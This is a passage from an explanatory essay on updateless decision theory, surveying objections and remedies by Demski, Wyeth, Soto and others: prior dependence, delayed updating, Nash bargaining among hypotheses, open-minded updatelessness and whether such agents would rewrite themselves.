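The critic replies that an agent that trusts such beliefs will use them once it learns what they are, and needs no new prior. Anna's plan already uses the forecast this way. The reply seems right for an ideal agent, whose plan covers everything it might come to believe. Demski points out that a real agent's later beliefs may be as large as its prior, or larger, so the prior can't contain every form they might take. That might make updating the easier method, but updateless choice would still be the ideal that real agents approximate. Demski also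 doubts that it is the ideal.

Demski therefore asks the critic to suppose that we know exactly what people value, can build an updateless machine to pursue it, and only need to choose its prior. The critic wants to use our own prior. A broader one would give up things we value for the sake of worlds we don't believe in, and a better-informed one might turn down trades we would endorse. But we don't know exactly what our prior is. Suppose we have narrowed it to two candidates, and a machine that weighted them equally would cause a catastrophe by the standards of the correct one. The critic agrees that the machine should find out which candidate is ours and switch to it. Demski answers that we are in the machine's position, since we are still working out which prior we endorse.

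He concludes that "prior reason" is not the same as "good reason". The two coincide in Nesov's problem because whoever analyses it gives the agent a prior that matches the coin. They can differ for Ben, who assigns heads a probability of 0.001. If Omega's coins land heads half the time, people with Ben's prior will miss many prizes, each for a reason that is sound by that prior.

*Coherent Care* (Demski 2026) evaluates a decision procedure by putting it into a problem and seeing how well it does. A problem is *calibrated* for a procedure if the expectations the problem supplies match what actually happens. For any problem that is calibrated in the sense Demski favours, some updateless procedure does best on average. But no single updateless procedure does best in all such problems, because each procedure has to come with its own prior. Demski calls this "a real cost of UDT". The main updating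 theories avoid it, since they need only the agent's present beliefs and options.

By this standard, Ben's refusal comes from a fault in his prior, not in how he uses it. He cannot discover this fault from the toss itself, because it landed tails as he expected.

### Consistency at the expense of learning

Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, is less willing to separate the prior from the method. Wyeth accepts the usual Bayesian requirements that beliefs be consistent with each other and over time. Under these requirements, a poor prior is a set of mistaken beliefs, which we can tolerate because reasonable priors tend to agree eventually. Wyeth thinks this reason for tolerance is lost with updateless choice, which also requires consistency with every commitment the agent would once have made.

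The harm from lasting dependence on the prior varies with how early the prior is. On the strongest view, the agent should honour commitments it would have made before it existed, in case someone reasoned about its design when deciding whether to build it. It would then have to judge those commitments using only what pure reason can establish about the universe. Wyeth is not sure that any prior is safe for this purpose unless it already amounts to near-perfect knowledge of our universe. The agent could instead start from the basic facts it knows soon after its creation. But then it might as well make its commitments at that moment, if it were able to think them all through at once.

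Wyeth objects most to including mathematical beliefs, because an agent might follow a stupid strategy forever after one mathematical error, and writes, "I just would not build a robot that way."

Evidence would correct some of these errors. Suppose Omega picks 23 strangers at random. If two share a birthday, it gives $500 to anyone who would have paid $100 had there been no match. Ben puts the chance of a match at 23 in 365, or about 6 per cent, when it is really about 51 per cent. Paying is worthwhile only if the chance is above one in six. There is no match, and by the time Omega asks for the money, Ben has read a proof of the correct figure. If his prior allowed for a mistake in his calculation, and he would have read the proof in either case, then both branches share this evidence and he pays. His mistake would last if he had been so certain of his calculation that no proof could change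 his mind. It could also last if the mathematical fact itself determined who got the prize, as it does when Omega uses a digit of π.

Wyeth's criticism therefore applies to linked choices whose fork comes no later than the correction, but not to branch-local choices such as Anna's at the bus stop.

As one remedy, Wyeth considers a prior that makes nearly all commitments look bad until the agent has become smart, but does not know how to construct one. Another remedy starts from evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about what will happen. The agent uses everything it currently knows to choose a policy, then rewrites itself to follow it. It would pay Omega if it had foreseen the offer before the toss. But if it could rewrite itself from the moment of its creation, it might commit to a policy while it still knew almost nothing. Wyeth expects it to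 handle mathematics somewhat better, since it can use whatever it has worked out each time it rewrites itself.

### No neutral rule for using information

Soto's objection would stand even if everyone's prior were reasonable. He illustrates it with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. Suppose a driver gets 10 if only the other swerves, 0 for swerving, and −20 in a crash. A driver who watches the other and then responds will never crash. But anyone who foresees this will keep going, so the watchful driver will swerve and get 0. A driver known to keep going no matter what might get 10.

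Letting an act depend on information therefore helps against some opponents and invites exploitation by others. This is why Soto claims that no belief-independent rule can determine when an agent should allow it. Learning everything first and then deciding which information to use doesn't avoid the problem. If that decision depends on everything the agent has learned, others can exploit it as before, and if it doesn't, the agent has in effect decided from its prior. Always updating is no more neutral, because whether it helps depends on which opponents the agent faces.

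Suppose Anna and Ben each believe that 80 per cent of drivers would give way to someone committed to keep going. Committing then has an expected value of 4, compared with 0 for swerving. Both commit, meet each other and crash. They may both have been right about drivers in general, and neither miscalculated.

Soto worries that agents will race to commit as early as possible, when they know least, so that others have to adapt to them. He thinks updateless agents will probably do worse on average in complex environments, partly because bad priors trap them and partly because different priors lead them to incompatible policies. He weighs these concerns against the appeal of planning in advance but does not claim that they refute it. Records of how other drivers behave could bring Anna and Ben to a common policy if they made their plans depend on those records. An agent that commits before considering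 what such records might show loses this chance.

### Updating after a delay

The most direct way to restore washout is to let the agent update after a delay. Let P<sub>n</sub> be the prior conditioned on the first n observations. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* names a condition, *Eventual Learning*, under which the agent at time t follows the updateless rule with P<sub>f(t)</sub> as its prior, where f(t) never decreases and grows without bound. If f(t) equals t, the agent updates on each observation immediately, but Demski has slower updating in mind.

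Suppose Anna's f lags a year behind, and Omega asks her to pay every week over the same coin toss. She pays for 52 weeks. Then the prior she is using includes the toss, and she stops. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, she keeps paying, because that prior does not yet include the current week's result. Lizard World also stops influencing her choices once she has been on Earth for a year.

Two agents that follow this rule can come to agree about linked choices. If their original priors meet the conditions of the merging theorem, the priors they use at time t will merge as f(t) grows. If their utilities are also bounded, each will eventually judge the other's plan to be almost as good as its own. They may still respond differently to some rare event in the past year.

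The drawback is dynamic inconsistency. Over 100 weeks with one coin, paying every week is worth $495,000 ex ante under Anna's original prior, and paying for only 52 weeks is worth $257,400. Before the toss, she would give up to $237,600 to bind herself to keep paying for the remaining 48 weeks. Dai's theory was meant to remove this kind of conflict between earlier and later selves. A longer lag reduces the conflict, but the old prior then influences the agent for longer, and Eventual Learning doesn't determine how long the lag should be.

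Demski uses Eventual Learning to show that an updateless agent can fail to learn in a way that seems bad. He does not necessarily endorse Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality. Several commenters, including Dai, saw nothing wrong with paying every week, and Demski conceded that the repeated mugging would probably persuade only people who already half agreed with him.

### Keeping the rule and restricting the prior

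Demski's other condition, *Learning-UDT*, does not change the updateless rule. It requires that for every n there is a time after which all the agent's choices maximise expected utility according to P<sub>n</sub>. The agent therefore ends up following its original prior, P<sub>0</sub>, as well as P<sub>1</sub>, P<sub>2</sub> and every later version, so the same acts must eventually be optimal under each of them.

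Anna's uniform prior for a coin meets this condition if Omega makes a new toss each week. In week 50, the best policy under her original prior is to use all the earlier tosses to estimate the chance of heads, and the same is true under that prior conditioned on the first ten tosses. If Omega uses the same toss every week, the condition fails, because the best policy is to pay forever under P<sub>0</sub> and to refuse forever under P<sub>1</sub>.

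An agent that meets the condition has no reason to wish it had bound itself, but its prior must be broad enough for the agent to learn about many kinds of problem, including counterfactual muggings, without letting old links control its actions forever. Demski leaves open whether such a prior exists, though he thinks Diffractor has made at least some progress on the question.

Such a prior has to limit the links between branches. Demski's critic objects that unless Demski can explain why this limit holds in reality, he is advising people to be deluded. Demski concedes for now that nothing in reality rules out Lizard World or endless muggings on one coin, but he gives two reasons for studying agents that assume a limit.

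A link that lasts forever is like a trap, because both prevent learning. A trap is a mistake that an agent can never undo. No agent can safely explore a world where any step might be fatal, so people who study learning often assume that there are no traps, without believing it. It may be useful to assume that there are no lasting links either, to see what agents could do without them. That justifies making the assumption in a theorem, but it doesn't give an agent grounds for believing it.

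The other reason is that links depend on the agent's beliefs. Omega's simulation matters to Anna only because she considers it accurate, and an agent with limited computing power can hold only finitely many such beliefs at once. Demski suspects that a limit might therefore come "for free" in some versions of the theory. He hasn't shown this, and an agent might form a new belief of the same kind every week, which would be enough for an endless mugging.

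### Letting hypotheses bargain

A third approach replaces the fixed weights with the outcome of a bargain. Demski gives a toy example in which an agent starts with $500 and Omega plans to visit it five times about a single coin toss. The agent treats heads and tails as two parties who will each get nothing if they fail to agree. It then applies the *Nash bargaining solution*, a standard rule for dividing gains, which here maximises the product of the two parties' final wealth.

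| Times the agent pays | Wealth if heads | Wealth if tails | Average at even odds | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | $5,450 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | $10,400 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | $15,350 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | $20,300 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | $25,250 | 0 |

Under the original updateless rule, the agent should pay all five times, and under the bargain it should pay twice. The recommended totals would be the same if the agent could instead pay any multiple of $100 up to $500 in a single visit, so the repetition itself makes no difference. Demski hoped this sensitivity to size would also limit Lizard World, if a fair bargain gave little to hypotheses that require influence over everything.

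*Geometric UDT* turns the idea into a definite proposal. The fallback, if there is no agreement, is whatever an updating agent would do. The agent then chooses the policy that maximises

Π<sub>i</sub> [E<sub>i</sub>(U | policy) − E<sub>i</sub>(U | fallback)],

where E<sub>i</sub> is the expectation under hypothesis i and the product runs over all the hypotheses. No hypothesis may do worse than under the fallback. The formula needs this proviso because, as a commenter pointed out, two losses multiplied together give a positive number.

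In the puppies and rainbows case, the fallback is to make whatever people turn out to value. If people want the same thing in both worlds, any change that helps one hypothesis hurts the other, so no change benefits both and the machine keeps to the fallback. Anna's and Ben's machines now both make puppies in the puppy world, although their priors still differ.

The same reasoning makes the agent refuse Omega if heads and tails are separate hypotheses, since paying loses $100 under the tails hypothesis and gains nothing there. The agent would pay if Omega also offered the reverse deal on the same toss, asking for $100 on heads and giving $10,000 on tails to those who would have paid. Accepting both deals gains $9,900 whichever way the coin lands, so Anna and Ben would both accept, whatever their priors.

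But the first deal loses money on average by Ben's own probabilities, and he would rather take only the second. Demski accepts this kind of loss. He distinguishes the agent's "honest" prior, which describes what it believes, from the "fair" prior that would justify the bargain. Because the bargain is efficient, some set of weights always justifies it. Here, any weight on heads between 1/101 and 100/101 justifies it.

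The outcome also depends on how we divide the prior into hypotheses. The agent pays in Nesov's original problem if its only hypothesis is "Omega tosses a fair coin", which covers both results. According to *Coherent Care*, an agent with only one hypothesis follows the original updateless rule, while an agent with a fine enough division updates completely. Bargaining therefore makes the agent less sensitive to its prior weights, but someone still has to choose the division, and evidence doesn't settle that choice either.

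Another problem arises when two hypotheses have exactly opposite utilities, because one can gain only if the other loses. Both gains must then be zero, which makes the whole product zero however much the remaining hypotheses could gain. The rule therefore ranks the fallback equally with a policy that is better under all the other hypotheses. If the set is so broad that every hypothesis has an exact opposite, any policy that improves on the fallback under some hypotheses is worse under others. Demski suggests bargaining only within a large coalition of hypotheses, but he hasn't worked out how to choose one.

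### Conceiving of new possibilities

All these remedies concern an agent whose prior already covers everything it will meet. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and SMK, 2023) considers agents that have never thought of some possibilities. When such an agent thinks of a new possibility, it works out what prior it should have had at the start if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then follows the best policy under that prior among those consistent with its past actions.

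Their example is another game of Chicken, given here with the payoffs used above. Anna faces a driver who predicts her policy perfectly and moves first. An ordinary predictor swerves if her policy is to keep going whatever the other driver does, so she plans to keep going. But the other driver doesn't swerve, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers keep going whatever they predict. Macé and colleagues call this type "crazy". If q is the prior probability she now thinks she should have given this type, keeping going has an ex ante value of 10(1 − q) − 20q, and a policy of swerving when the other driver doesn't has an ex ante value of 0. She swerves if q is above one third.

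Anna replaces an incomplete prior with a fuller one and remains updateless with respect to the new one. If she decides that q should have been 0.1, she keeps going and crashes. This differs from conditioning on what she saw, which, given her plan to keep going, would make her certain that the driver was crazy, and she would swerve for any q above zero.

Being open-minded in this way lets others exploit her. Suppose she would settle on a q of one half. An ordinary predictor can foresee that if he keeps going, she will think of crazy drivers and swerve. So he keeps going, and she gets 0 instead of the 10 she would have got by never changing her mind. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid such exploitation and follow the policy that is best by its revised prior, and they prefer following the policy. An agent that ignores new possibilities is consistent but may act on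 a badly incomplete view of the world, and it may have no instructions if it discovers that its planned act is impossible.

Open-mindedness of this kind doesn't remove the dependence on the prior. It wouldn't change Anna and Ben's disagreement about the bronze coin, since both had already conceived of heads and tails. It also requires some way to set the revised prior, which Macé and colleagues leave open. One proposal, *reverse Bayesianism*, keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged when the agent adds a new one. Critics object that conceiving of a new possibility can be a reason to change those relative probabilities. Either way, two agents that start with different relative probabilities, or revise their priors by different principles, can go on disagreeing.

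In a comment on Demski's essay, one of the three authors added that the agent might also revise its prior by reflecting on the principles for setting priors. This would allow for an objective prior, if one exists. Agents that found it would then agree even about old coins, though they would agree because of philosophical argument rather than evidence about the coin.

The term has since broadened. LessWrong's topic page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski edited in May 2026, applies it to approaches that let some probabilities change without fully updating on evidence. *Coherent Care* mentions another version, in which the agent keeps a prior alongside its posterior as part of its current state of mind, so the prior can change when the agent adopts new concepts.

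### Whether an updateless agent would stay updateless

The critic argued against updating late because the agent would want to make itself updateless. This counts in favour of updateless agents only if they would not want to change themselves too. In 2024, Demski knew of no theorem showing that they would not.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, then sketched several. The simplest concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, as Dai's corrected theory requires. It assumes that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another available policy produces the same behaviour without the rewriting. The two have the same value, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

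Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation has no later decisions to trust or distrust. They prove a similar result for Dai's first version, which chooses one act at a time, but only under stronger assumptions, including that the agent can tell how valuable its best later choice will be without knowing what that choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

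The assumption about outward behaviour is also open to dispute. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* had argued earlier that updateless agents probably would want to change, because a decision made now and the same decision made later may be evidence about different things. For example, a person might program an AI to take some action, or the AI might decide a thousand years later whether to take it. The person's choice is mostly evidence about what other people would do, while the AI's is mostly evidence about other advanced AIs. Demski answered that a theorem could assume such differences away, since they concern how an agent reaches a decision and not what it does. The commenter agreed that this would probably defeat the counterexample but called it a big assumption.

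For agents with limited computing power, the question is still open. Demski and colleagues describe the prior of such an agent as "terrible", because its earliest beliefs about mathematics can be almost anything. They want the agent to act as though it had updated whenever that is advantageous, and they conjecture conditions that might make this possible. In January 2026, Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* described his follow-up paper as an incremental improvement. The follow-up allows any act to have some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning, whereas the earlier paper treated self-modification as a separate kind of act that always works. An undated manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to replace the assumption of perfect self-knowledge with errors that shrink on average as the agent learns, but it needs further assumptions about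 the agent or its environment.

Even a complete theorem would not show that an agent's prior was good. Ben judges any change to himself by the prior that gives heads a probability of 0.001. By that prior, becoming someone who pays for the bronze coin would be worse than staying as he is, so he would choose not to change.
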